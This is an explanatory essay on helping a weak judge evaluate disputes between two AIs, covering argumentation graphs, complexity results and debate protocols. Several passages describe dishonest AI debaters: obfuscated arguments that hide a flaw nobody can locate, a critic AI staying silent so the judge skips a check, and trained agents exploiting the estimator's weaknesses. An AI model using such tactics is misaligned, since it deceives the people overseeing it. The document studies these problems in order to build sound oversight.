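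But stability covers only the uncertain items on the list. If the judge finds that the code releases the lock, then according to the table the patch is unsafe no matter how the other items are resolved. The supporter might then argue that the operating system prevents overlapping writes to this file. That argument would defeat (b), and it was not on the list. Either the rules must set a point after which the AIs may add no new arguments, or the judge must accept that a later argument may reopen the verdict.

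Completions can also describe impossible situations. If (d) had stayed in the graph as a separate uncertain argument, one completion would contain both (c) and (d), so the code would both hold the lock throughout and release it. Odekerken (2024), in *Arguing with incomplete information*, avoids this by building arguments from rules and observations and excluding contradictory combinations of observations. She prefers this structured version for reasoning with rules.

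### The Dutch police's intake system

The Dutch police have used stability and relevance in practice since September 2019. They receive about 40,000 complaints of online trade fraud a year, according to Odekerken, Borg and Bex, in *Estimating Stability for Efficient Argument-based Inquiry*. People used to fill in a fixed web form, but they often left out facts that determine whether a case is legally fraud, and analysts had to contact them for the missing details. The police now use a program that asks only questions whose answers could still affect its advice. Odekerken describes how it works:

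1. The complainant explains in ordinary language what happened.
2. The program extracts facts from the text by looking for set patterns, and the complainant corrects any mistakes.
3. It applies 43 handwritten rules to these facts to build arguments about what the police should do. According to one rule, it is fraud if the complainant paid, received nothing and fell for a deceptive trick.
4. It tests whether any further answer could change the advice.
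5. If so, it asks the relevant question with the highest priority and returns to step 3. If not, it gives its advice and the reasons for it.

In Odekerken's invented example, someone agrees to buy a PlayStation from "fred fraudster" and hasn't received it after two weeks. The buyer doesn't say in the complaint whether they paid, which is essential for deciding whether this was fraud, so the program would have to ask.

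The program can ask about fifteen facts. Each can be true, false or unknown, which gives 3¹⁵ = 14,348,907 possible states of knowledge. Excluding combinations that make no sense, such as a fake proof of delivery for a package that nobody ordered, leaves 5,443,200 and spares some complainants a pointless question. To test whether its advice is stable without going through all of these, the program uses an approximation that takes 1.7 milliseconds on average. If the test finds that the advice is stable, it is. But the test sometimes misses stability, and the program may then ask an unnecessary question, which a judge would prefer to stopping too early.

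People have used the system more than 300,000 times. Police analysts later assess the submitted complaints, usually without relying on the program's advice, and agree with it in about 85% of cases. Some disagreements arise because the analysts have newer information, for instance about a web shop that the police have since investigated. The agreement rate depends on the quality of the rules as much as on the choice of questions, so it is weak evidence of how much time the relevance test saves.

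A dispute between AIs would be harder in two ways. First, police experts and prosecutors helped write the rules and the list of questions in advance, so it is clear what "any further answer" covers, but two AIs can keep adding arguments. Second, the program treats the complainant's answers as observations that no argument can attack. A weak judge's findings could be treated the same way, but the judge will sometimes be wrong.

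A second police system, which helps analysts recognise fraudulent web shops, produces reports much like those a judge would need. In Odekerken's example, the report gives a provisional verdict that a shop seems honest, because its company registration and tax numbers check out. It also gives a fact that would change the verdict (payments going to a foreign bank account) and a way for the analyst to check it (making a payment).

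Neither system works out the best order for its questions. The intake system's designers gave each question a fixed priority. Odekerken suggests deriving the order from records of past use or from the probability of each answer. Ranking questions by the ratio of probability to cost, as in the patch example, is one way to do this.

### Diagnostic arguments

Intelligence analysts face a similar problem when they want to know which pieces of evidence their conclusions depend on. In a technique called the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, they imagine removing one item of evidence and ask whether their conclusions would change. It is hard to reason as though one had never seen a piece of evidence. Robinson, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *On Diagnostic Arguments in Abstract Argumentation*, propose an algorithm that does this with a graph:

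1. Compute all the complete labellings and treat them as equally likely.
2. Split the arguments into two groups, and measure how much the labels of one group reveal about the labels of the other.
3. Remove one argument and its attacks, and measure again.
4. Subtract the second measurement from the first. The difference is the argument's diagnosticity score for that split.
5. Repeat this for every argument and every split.

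The measurement in step 2 is mutual information, in bits:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) × log₂ [*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*) × *P*(*y*))],

where *x* and *y* range over the possible labels of the two groups.

Robinson and colleagues tried the algorithm on one abstract graph with five arguments. Arguments *r*, *s* and *t* attack one another, *r* and *s* also attack *q*, and *q* attacks *p*. The graph has four complete labellings. The labels of *p* and *q* give 1.5 bits of information about those of the other three arguments, and removing *t* reduces this to 0.9, so *t* scores 0.6 for that split. Across all sixteen splits, *t* had the highest scores. This fits the graph, because *q* can be in only if *t* defeats both *r* and *s*.

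We can apply the formula to the patch dispute by putting (a) in one group and the other five arguments in a second. The labels of those five determine the label of (a), so the mutual information equals the uncertainty about (a), which is 1.35 bits. Removing (c) makes (a) out in every labelling, so the uncertainty falls to zero and (c) scores 1.35. Removing (d) raises the uncertainty to 1.58 bits, because (a) is then equally often in, out and undecided, so (d) scores −0.23. The scores differ widely even though the same ten minutes of reading would refute one of the two claims. The judge doesn't know beforehand which one, so neither score measures how useful the reading would be.

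The scores have other weaknesses as a way to find cruxes. The algorithm does not take into account which argument is the main question, so an argument may score highly because it affects claims the judge doesn't care about. An AI can also distort the scores by starting more disputes, which changes the number of labellings. Robinson and colleagues have not yet compared the scores with analysts' judgements, and they acknowledge that the method takes a lot of computation.

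### Combining the methods

The three methods need different information and answer different questions.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Critical sets and issues | The graph | Small sets of claims that determine every label, and groups of claims whose labels move together |
| Stability and relevance | The graph, the uncertain items and the main claim | Whether the judge can stop, and every item that could still matter |
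| Diagnostic arguments | The graph and a semantics that allows several labellings | Scores for the effect of removing each argument |

Relevance is the best starting point for a judge, because it is the only one of the three that takes the main question into account. Issues can then show which checks are substitutes for one another. The diagnostic scores seem less useful, except perhaps as a rough guide to order when nobody can estimate the probabilities. None of the methods includes the cost of a check. A judge could combine them like this:

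1. Mark every disputed claim and every doubtful attack as uncertain.
2. Delete each argument that has no path of attacks leading to the main claim.
3. List the relevant items that remain.
4. Within each issue, choose the cheapest claim that the judge can check with an acceptable error rate.
5. Start with the check that has the best chance of settling the verdict for its cost.
6. Add the result to the graph and repeat from step 2 until the verdict is stable.

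*Finding Relevant Updates in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (Odekerken, 2024) is the source of step 2 and gives the first algorithms that list every relevant item in such a graph. Odekerken proved that this deletion doesn't change the list under grounded or complete semantics. A version of steps 3 and 6 was tested in the police system, with rules that experts wrote by hand. Steps 4 and 5 are only a proposal. Steps 3 and 4 can take a lot of computation on a large graph.

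Suppose the AIs had also argued about whether the patch names its variables well. That argument has no path of attacks to (a), so the program would delete it. It would then list the lock and the public function as relevant and choose the quickest check for each, which is reading the retry path for the lock and looking up the function in the documentation. With even odds on each claim, the judge would begin with the documentation. If the documentation lists the removed function as public, the judge can reject the patch after two minutes, without opening the code.

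## Estimating the cost of the search

A person can work out every labelling of the patch dispute by hand, but the number of labellings can grow exponentially as arguments are added. Suppose the critic raises twenty objections and the supporter denies each of them. Each objection and its denial attack each other, and each pair has three possible labellings, so the graph has 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 complete labellings. Twenty checks, one for each pair, are still enough to settle every objection. A program can find those checks without listing the labellings, because the pairs don't affect one another. The number of labellings is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to find a crux. How much the arguments affect one another matters more, as does whether a judge can verify what someone else's search has found.

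### Worst-case costs

The table below gives the cost of each question in the worst case. Apart from the entries marked P, every question is complete for its class, which means that it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as anything else in it. A fast method for one NP-complete question would give a fast method for all of NP. Four of the classes are new here, and the last three of them are levels of the polynomial hierarchy:

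- **DP** contains the questions that combine an NP question with a coNP question, where the answer is yes only if both answers are yes.
- **Σ₂** contains questions of the form "is there an *x* such that every *y* passes a quick test?"
- **Π₂** contains questions of the form "does every *x* have a *y* that passes a quick test?"
- **Σ₃** contains questions of the form "is there an *x* such that every *y* has a *z* that passes a quick test?"

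| What someone has to verify | Cost | Is the answer stable? | Is an uncertain item relevant to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grounded labelling accepts a claim | P | coNP | NP |
| At least one preferred labelling accepts it | NP | Π₂ | Σ₂ |
| Every preferred labelling accepts it | Π₂ | Π₂ | Σ₃ |
| At least one stable labelling accepts it | NP | Π₂ | Σ₂ |
| Every stable labelling accepts it | coNP | coNP | Σ₂ |
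| The grounded labelling accepts it, in a fragment of ASPIC+ | P | coNP | Σ₂ |
| A set of arguments is critical | coNP | – | – |
| A set is a minimal critical set, or is an issue | DP | – | – |

The complexity results for acceptance come from a survey by Dvořák and Dunne, *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*. *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* provides those for stability and relevance in abstract graphs. Booth and colleagues proved the results on critical sets and issues for complete labellings only, and left other semantics as an open problem. The ASPIC+ row comes from *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*, by Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues. Their fragment has no strict rules and treats observations as certain, as the Dutch police's intake system does.

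A program can build the grounded labelling in at most as many rounds as there are arguments, so even a weak judge can recompute it without trusting either AI. Checking whether a claim is accepted in every preferred labelling is much harder because it requires one search inside another. The outer search looks for a labelling in which the claim isn't accepted, and the inner search confirms that this labelling is preferred by ruling out every larger admissible set. The inner search alone is coNP-complete. Checking whether the claim is accepted in at least one preferred labelling avoids the inner search, since any admissible set that contains the claim can be extended to a preferred one.

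Deciding stability is hard even for the grounded labelling because *n* uncertain items can produce 2ⁿ completions. Each completion takes little time to label, but twenty uncertain items can produce about a million. In ASPIC+, deciding relevance is one complexity level harder than deciding stability. Odekerken and colleagues call a possible observation relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of new observations that would make the conclusion stable, so anyone who proposes such a set must also show that it does so.

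A judge can sometimes make the problem easier by asking about a whole position. Xiong and Zhang proved that, under admissible, complete and stable semantics, a program can test in polynomial time whether an uncertain item is relevant to the acceptance of a given set of arguments. In the patch dispute, the supporter could commit to {a, c, f}, which says that the patch is safe, the code holds the lock and the function was never public. The program could quickly list the uncertain items relevant to that position. But the patch could still be safe for some other reason if the position fails, so this tests the supporter's case and doesn't quite test whether the patch is safe. Xiong and Zhang found no comparable method for the grounded semantics.

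### From a logical formula to a critical set

To show that verifying a critical set is coNP-complete, Booth and colleagues turn logical formulas into frameworks. The formulas are lists of clauses, and each clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. An example is "(*x* or *y*) and (not *x* or *z*)". Asking whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause is the standard NP-complete question, known as SAT. The translation, which goes back to work by Dimopoulos and Torres in 1996, has three steps:

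1. For each variable, add one argument that it is true and one that it is false. The two attack each other.
2. For each clause, add an argument that the clause fails. Every alternative in the clause attacks this argument.
3. Add an argument that the whole formula holds. Every argument from step 2 attacks it.

Some complete labelling accepts the last argument exactly when the formula has a solution. The patch graph has nearly the same structure. Arguments (c) and (d) represent the two values of a variable, (b) is the claim that a clause fails, and (a) is the claim that the whole formula holds. The formula is "the code holds the lock throughout, and the function was never public".

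Booth and colleagues then add three arguments, which in the patch example could be (g) that the release must wait, (h) that it goes out on Monday, and (i) that it goes out on Tuesday. The claim that the patch is safe attacks (g). Argument (g) attacks both (h) and (i), which also attack each other. The question is then whether the set of all the arguments except (h) and (i) is critical.

If some labelling accepts (a), then (g) is out in that labelling and nothing decides between Monday and Tuesday. Two labellings therefore agree on the whole set but differ on the day, so the set isn't critical. If no labelling accepts (a), then (g) is always in or undecided. Both days are out when (g) is in and undecided when (g) is undecided, so the set determines everything and is critical. Verifying the critical set is therefore the same task as showing that nobody can consistently defend the patch. This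 is easy for the patch, because one of the nine labellings accepts (a) and so the set isn't critical. But for a framework built from a formula with thousands of clauses, the check can be as hard as any problem in coNP.

Checking that a set is a minimal critical set is in DP because it combines a coNP question, whether the set is critical, with an NP question, whether it stops being critical whichever member is removed. Testing one removal at a time is enough because adding arguments to a critical set always leaves it critical. Checking that a set is an issue requires showing both that its members' labels vary together and that no outside argument's label varies with them.

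A framework can also have a great many minimal critical sets. Booth and colleagues give frameworks of *n* arguments with at least 2^(*n*/3) such sets. The dispute with twenty objections has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, because a set can contain either the objection or its denial from each pair. All these sets have twenty members, so the judge would learn nothing new from a list of them.

### When the AIs search and the judge verifies

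These results describe how much computation the judge needs to do all the work alone. In a dispute between capable AIs, the AIs can search for the answers while the judge runs a small trusted program to verify them. For this, the judge needs each answer to come with a short proof.

| An AI's claim | Short proof | Short refutation |
|---|---|---|
| This set is critical. | None known in general | Two complete labellings that agree on the set and differ elsewhere |
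| The verdict is stable under the grounded semantics. | None known in general | Two completions with different verdicts |
| This item is relevant under the grounded semantics. | One way of settling all the other items that leaves the verdict dependent on this one | None known in general |

The table's "none known in general" entries follow from completeness. If the missing short proofs or refutations always existed for even one of these kinds of claim, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt. This pattern is useful for oversight because an AI can give the judge a short proof that something matters, but its claim that the judge can ignore everything else has to be tested by letting the other AI try to refute it.

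Suppose the supporter says that the lock alone settles the full patch dispute, so that {c} is a critical set. The critic can refute this with two labellings. In both, (c) is in, and (b) and (d) are out. In the first, (f) and (a) are in, and (e) is out. In the second, (e) is in, and (f) and (a) are out. The judge's program checks each labelling by comparing every argument's label with its attackers' labels, which means following seven arrows. For a graph of a thousand arguments, the refutation would be two lists of a thousand labels, which a computer could still check with very little work. The refutation also shows what the supporter left out, because the labellings first differ at the public function.

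If the critic offers no refutation, the result is harder to interpret, because the set may be critical or the critic may have missed a refutation. Suppose the judge initially gives the set a 50% chance of being critical, and the critic finds an existing refutation 90% of the time. The critic's failure then raises that probability to 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. If the critic finds only half of existing refutations, the probability rises to 67%. If the critic would also prefer that the judge not look into the public function, its silence is not evidence that the set is critical. The judge would need some record of how often this AI finds refutations in graphs of similar difficulty, and a reason to think it is trying.

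Exact solvers offer stronger evidence. A SAT solver is a program that searches for a solution to a logical formula, and many can write out a proof when no solution exists. Someone could encode the statement "two complete labellings agree on this set and differ elsewhere" as a formula. If a solver proves that the formula has no solution, the set is critical, and the judge's program can check the proof without trusting whoever ran the solver. The proof may be far too long in the worst case, but often it isn't. Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner (2025), in *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*, report using checked proofs to confirm answers from argumentation programs, but applying such proofs to critical sets is only a proposal.

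Some critical sets have a short proof of another kind. *Augmenting Tractable Fragments of Abstract Argumentation* (Ordyniak and Szeider, 2011) studies sets whose removal leaves a graph without loops. Once a program knows the labels of such a set, it can work out the rest by following the arrows and applying the conditions for a complete labelling. Because no loops remain, every other argument gets exactly one label, so the set is critical. The judge only has to confirm that removing the set leaves no loops. Removing (c) and (f) from the patch graph breaks both of its loops, so an AI can use this proof to show that {c, f} is critical.

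The test misses some critical sets. For example, {b, f} is critical, but removing it leaves (c) and (d) attacking each other. The test also rejects the empty set for the loop of three tools, although that set is critical. A looser test accepts it by requiring only that the removal leave no loops with an even number of arguments. This is enough because a graph can have more than one complete labelling only if it contains such a loop. Finding the smallest set that breaks every loop is NP-complete, but here the AIs would do the search.

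### Graphs that are easier than the worst case

Ordyniak and Szeider use the same idea to speed up the search. If removing *k* arguments breaks every loop, a program can try all 3ᵏ ways of labelling those arguments and follow the arrows each time. This finds every complete labelling, and the exponential part of the running time depends on *k*, not on the size of the graph. If removing five arguments breaks every loop in a dispute with a thousand arguments, the search takes 243 rounds. Twenty separate mutual attacks would still take 3²⁰ rounds, so that case needs another method.

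One way to shorten the search is to split the graph into groups of arguments that are connected by loops and solve each group separately, starting with those that no other group attacks. The twenty objections and their denials form twenty groups of two, with three labellings each. A program can examine these sixty labellings and pass the results up to the claim that the patch is safe. In a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues, 2023), Lars Bengel describes a related approach that builds an accepted set in steps, each resolving one conflict. The order of the steps shows which arguments someone must accept first. In the patch dispute, someone can accept (a) only after accepting (c) and (f).

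Another method uses treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A tree has treewidth 1. According to *QBF as an Alternative to Courcelle's Theorem* (2018), a program can test whether some preferred labelling accepts a claim in time 2^O(*k*) × *n*, where *k* is the treewidth and *n* the size of the graph. Testing whether every preferred labelling accepts it takes time 2^(2^O(*k*)) × *n*. With *k* fixed, doubling the size of the graph roughly doubles the time. Both the patch dispute and the version with twenty objections have treewidth 1, since a mutual attack counts as a single link. Treewidth would probably be higher in a dispute where many arguments draw on the same few facts and attack one another across topics.

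A dispute between exactly two AIs may also be faster to search. If neither AI attacks its own arguments, every arrow runs from one side to the other, so the graph is bipartite. Dvořák and Dunne describe a fast method for such graphs. The program takes all of one side's arguments, deletes those the side can't defend, and repeats this until nothing changes. Each remaining argument is accepted in at least one preferred labelling.

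In the patch dispute, the supporter's three arguments all survive this process, and so do the critic's three. If the judge finds that the code releases the lock, (c) disappears and the supporter can no longer defend (a) against the data-loss objection, so only (f) is left. The same method shows whether every preferred labelling accepts a claim, because this happens exactly when no preferred labelling accepts any of the claim's attackers. This reduces a Π₂ question to a polynomial one.

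Ordyniak and Szeider show, however, that both acceptance questions can become intractable if a graph is one argument away from being bipartite. A third AI could cause this by contributing one argument that both sides attack. Even in a bipartite graph, deciding whether two given arguments can be accepted together is NP-hard. Critical sets depend on combinations of labels, so finding them may also remain hard.

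### What current solvers can do

The most recent International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation, held in 2025, gives an idea of how programs perform on larger graphs. Apostolakis and colleagues gave the programs 322 graphs, each with at least 100 arguments, and allowed twenty minutes per question. A program that ran out of time or memory scored 2,400 seconds for that question. Mu-toksia won on the question of whether at least one complete or preferred labelling accepts a given argument, averaging 88.2 seconds, so it failed on at most 11 graphs. It also won on the Π₂ question of whether every preferred labelling accepts the argument, averaging 127.2 seconds, so it failed on at most 17.

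Graphs of real disputes are often much smaller. For example, none of the acts of *Twelve Angry Men* that Sanayei and colleagues used has enough arguments to qualify for the competition. But most of the competition's graphs came from generators, and a graph that an AI had deliberately made hard could behave quite differently. The organisers also didn't test critical sets, stability or relevance. In 2021 they dropped the task of listing every labelling, and Robinson and colleagues' diagnostic scores depend on that task.

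Approximate programs had only a minute for each question and were allowed to give wrong answers. On acceptance in every preferred labelling, the best program gave 306 correct answers and the weakest gave 284. On acceptance in every stable labelling, the scores ranged from 307 to 167. A judge would also need to know how often a program wrongly reports a claim as settled, an error that the police's approximate stability test never makes.

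Exact methods may now be fast enough to replace that approximation. Odekerken and colleagues found that exact programs for stability and relevance in ASPIC+ ran fast enough on real police data for use in a live system. Exact programs can still contain bugs. ICCMA's *Results and Data* (2025) notes a conflicting answer in the track for graphs that change over time, the track closest to a judge who adds findings one by one. The judge should therefore ask for a labelling or a proof wherever one exists, even from a supposedly exact program.

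### The cost of producing the arguments

All these figures assume that someone has already built the graph. Dvořák and Dunne divide the work into three parts: constructing the arguments and attacks, deciding which arguments to accept, and drawing conclusions from them. The first can take by far the most computation. Suppose an AI argues for the patch in a chain of twenty steps, and each step has two independent reasons, such as a log entry and a line of code. An argument for the final conclusion uses one reason at each step, so 40 rules produce 2²⁰, or more than a million, different arguments for the same claim. A program that wrote out the whole graph first would have to construct all of them before it could label any.

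The program can avoid this by working with the rules directly. Odekerken and colleagues redefine the grounded labelling in terms of which rules apply and which of those are defeated by other rules. In the example, the program tracks 40 rules instead of a million arguments. This approach keeps acceptance in P for their fragment of ASPIC+. It also helps the judge, who can check one disputed log entry instead of the half a million arguments that rely on it.

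The underlying logic can also make a dispute harder to search. Dvořák and Dunne compare several logics within assumption-based argumentation, a framework that builds arguments from rules and assumptions. For simple logic programs, where deriving a conclusion takes polynomial time, deciding whether every preferred extension supports a statement is Π₂-complete, as it is for abstract graphs. The problem rises to the third level of the polynomial hierarchy in default logic, where deriving a conclusion can itself be coNP-complete, and to the fourth in autoepistemic logic, which reasons about an agent's own beliefs. Two AIs that argue in a very expressive language can therefore make their dispute harder to evaluate without adding any disagreements.

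The number of possible arguments may be infinite. *Complexity in Finitary Argumentation* (2025) points out that infinite frameworks arise in several practical domains, and a dispute between two AIs comes close to being one if they can always think of another objection. Limiting the number of arguments keeps the graph finite but may exclude the decisive objection.

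## Narrowing the dispute round by round when the whole graph is out of reach

When two AIs could produce a million arguments or an endless series of objections, they can limit the graph to the part that bears on one disagreement. In recursive debate, one AI splits its claim into smaller sub-claims and the other picks one to contest. They repeat this until they reach a sub-claim small enough for the judge to assess, and the judge sees only that one. This works only if the AI that picks can reach a false sub-claim whenever the main claim is false. Since 2018, theorists have been working out when this is possible.

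### Splitting a claim in half

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are 50,847,535 primes below one billion, which is one too many. She must also say how many there are below 500 million, which fixes her count for the upper half. At least one of the two counts is wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that range in half, and after thirty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and test whether that number is prime.

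Halving also works on calculations that run step by step. Suppose Alice simulates a million steps of some process. She states the result after 500,000 steps, and Bob says which half contains the error. They repeat this on that half, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single step. The process has to be deterministic, since otherwise two honest runs could give different results.

With perfect play, a debate before a polynomial-time judge can answer any question in PSPACE. The proof uses the standard fact that every such question can be written in the form "is there a move such that, for every reply, there is a move...", ending in a quick test. Alice makes the moves, Bob makes the replies, and the judge runs the test.

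The judge doesn't need to read much of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits a judge has to read. Suppose the question is what a circuit with a million logic gates outputs. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number (20 bits), its claimed value and the values of its two inputs, 23 bits in total. The paper proves that any question a polynomial-length debate can decide can also be decided by a debate in which the judge reads a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the question's length.

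In another of their games, the debaters trace a path through a circuit of AND and OR gates, taking turns to choose which input to follow. The persuasion game for the grounded labelling has much the same form, but the players follow attacks between arguments instead of wires between gates. A recursive debate can therefore trace a path through an attack graph without anyone having drawn the graph.

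These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. To say which half of Alice's count is wrong, Bob has to know how many primes that half contains. He can count the primes among a billion numbers, but not among all 200-digit numbers.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

A debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a number *x* that is the product of two large, randomly chosen primes. Alice claims that *x* is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and *x* into ten intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a fast test that shows *x* has factors, so he knows at least one of her ten statements is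 false. But the test doesn't find the factors, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm that does. If he guesses an interval, Alice divides it into ten smaller ones and he has to guess again.

An AI can do this without cryptography. Suppose the patch is unsafe and Alice defends it. She chooses some statement *S* that neither debater can settle and splits her claim in two: "*S* is true" and "if *S* is true, the patch is safe". Exactly one of these is false, but Bob would have to settle *S* to know which. Alice can defend *S* the same way with a new statement *R*, claiming "if *R*, then *S*" and "if that conditional is true, then *S* is true". After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 possible end points, and only one is false. A judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find it correct, just as they would if the patch were safe.

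Obfuscated arguments also emerged unplanned in Barnes's earlier experiments, not only in splits as artificial as this one, which a judge might distrust. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that debaters may tend to drift towards such arguments.

The problem also makes it harder to record a dispute as a graph. If the rules require each attack to name its exact target, an honest critic who knows only that the argument fails somewhere cannot make a legal attack.

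### Writing out the whole argument

One remedy is to require debaters to break large claims into smaller steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), Alice writes out her entire argument in enough detail for a person to check. Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step and the few others it depends on. Alice could not use her ten intervals here, because writing that argument out in full would take a step for every possible factor.

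If the argument has *T* steps, an honest debater must do on the order of *T* log *T* work, and the judge makes the same number of human judgements whatever the value of *T*. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. It assumes that the AIs can accurately predict what a human would say about any step, since Bob uses these predictions to find the mistake.

The paper also has a version for cases where people disagree with one another. In its example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice reviews the studies. She leaves one out and says that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

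This version needs a further condition, because small errors in such estimates can add up over a long argument. The condition is that if every estimate is off by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most *K* times that amount. The number of human judgements then grows with *K*². A poll's average easily meets the condition, since a few wrong answers hardly move it, but whether an odd number of people said yes does not, because one wrong answer changes the result.

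The main drawback of this protocol is the amount of writing it requires. For a large change to a program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. An AI might quickly reach a correct conclusion through reasoning that can't be written out at a manageable length for humans to read, and the protocol can't help in that case.

### Putting probabilities on sub-claims

Prover-estimator debate, the subject of the 2025 paper, uses recursion again, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

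1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the current claim into *q* sub-claims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the possible answers to the sub-claims.
4. Alice scores if Bob's new probabilities conflict with his earlier one in the direction she named, and loses points if they conflict the other way.
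5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and they repeat from step 2. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice hides one false statement among ten and neither debater can find it. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one. Alice then has to pick a statement where his figure is badly wrong, but whichever she picks, he is probably off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he is off by about one percentage point, so she gains very little by obfuscating.

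However, a dishonest Bob could give the same probabilities when all ten statements are true, and an honest Alice would gain just as little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prevent this by requiring honest arguments to be stable. A split is *ρ*-stable if, for every *ε*, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρ* × *ε* of being wrong when each sub-claim's answer has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong. An argument that fails if any one of ten statements is false has *ρ* = 10. Alice's possible reward grows by a factor of *ρ* each round, so that catching Bob late makes up for her earlier losses.

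They prove that in a debate of *d* rounds, an honest Alice who can answer every sub-claim and has a stable split can guarantee an expected payoff of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does. They also prove, without requiring stability, that for any strategy Alice adopts, Bob has a strategy that holds her average payoff to about 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. When an honest Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses even though she is right. Buhl and colleagues write in their safety case that the protocol then returns no answer, which is better than a false one.

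The proof has several limits. Bob's computation grows in proportion to *q* × 2^(3*q*), which is 1,536 for three sub-claims but more than ten billion for ten. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so it doesn't show that the judge can identify the right side on a particular one. Finally, Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, an arrangement called a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it.

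The main theorem in an earlier preprint of the paper contained an error because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and they are co-authors of the July 2026 version.

Real models may not learn to play this way. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents on prover-estimator games, and the agents settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or on play that conveyed no information. Lechner and colleagues give a theoretical reason for caution about debate in general, which is that debaters may be unable to find a winning strategy even when one exists. They construct cases in which two opposed debaters can never learn the right answers, while two cooperating ones learn them after a constant number of mistakes.

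### Choosing a sub-claim by sensitivity

Li, Xun and Chen went on to design a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, start from a rule that everyone accepts before the debate, called the aggregator. It takes the answers to *q* sub-claims and returns the answer to the claim they support. It might require all the sub-claims to be true, or most of them. The debate then goes like this:

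1. Alice answers the main question.
2. She splits the current claim into *q* sub-claims and answers each one yes or no. If the aggregator doesn't turn these answers into the answer she gave for the current claim, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity *ρ* exceeds an agreed limit, she loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation.
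5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until they have gone down *d* levels. A human judges the last sub-claim, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

The measure of sensitivity, fractional block sensitivity, comes from the study of how many questions an algorithm must ask. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims whose answers, if all of them were reversed, would change the aggregator's result. Bob gives each sub-claim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1. He makes the sum of all the weights as small as he can:

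*ρ* = minimum of Σ *t*ᵢ, subject to Σ *t*ᵢ ≥ 1 over the members of every sensitive block.

This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem. Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same solution value. Here the dual assigns a weight *w* to each sensitive block instead of each sub-claim. It maximizes the total weight, with the constraint that the weights of the blocks containing any given sub-claim add up to at most 1. Li and colleagues define *ρ* by this dual. Having both forms is convenient because any valid set of block weights gives a lower bound on *ρ*, and any valid set of sub-claim weights gives an upper bound.

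Bob picks sub-claim *i* with probability *t*ᵢ/Σ *t*. If Alice's answer to the current claim is false, some of her answers to the sub-claims must be false too, and correcting them all would change the aggregator's result. The false answers therefore form a sensitive block, so their weights add up to at least 1, while all the weights together add up to at most *ρ*. Bob therefore picks a false answer with probability at least 1/*ρ*, even though he doesn't know which answers are false. The same reasoning applies at every level, so in a debate of *d* levels he catches a false main answer with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*.

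One debate will usually miss the flaw, so the debaters repeat the whole procedure. About *ρ*^*d* × log *n* repetitions are enough to make the chance of missing it very small.

### Ninety-nine papers

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. A majority is 50, so her conclusion is false only if she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can give each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, which makes *ρ* = 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues divide the fractions instead (two thirds of all papers by one sixth) and get 4. If Alice is lying, Bob has about a one in four chance of exposing her by picking one of the 66 papers at random.

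If each paper's support depends on 99 smaller claims of the same kind, and each of those on 99 more, the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 paths. With *ρ* = 4, one debate has at least a 1/4³ = 1/64 chance of catching a false answer. A judge who wants a 95% chance of catching it needs 191 debates, each ending in one human judgement.

The saving depends on how large a majority Alice claims.

| Papers claimed in support | Failures needed to overturn the result | *ρ* | *ρ*³ |
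|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 1.98 | 8 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.88 | 59 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.45 | 162 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |

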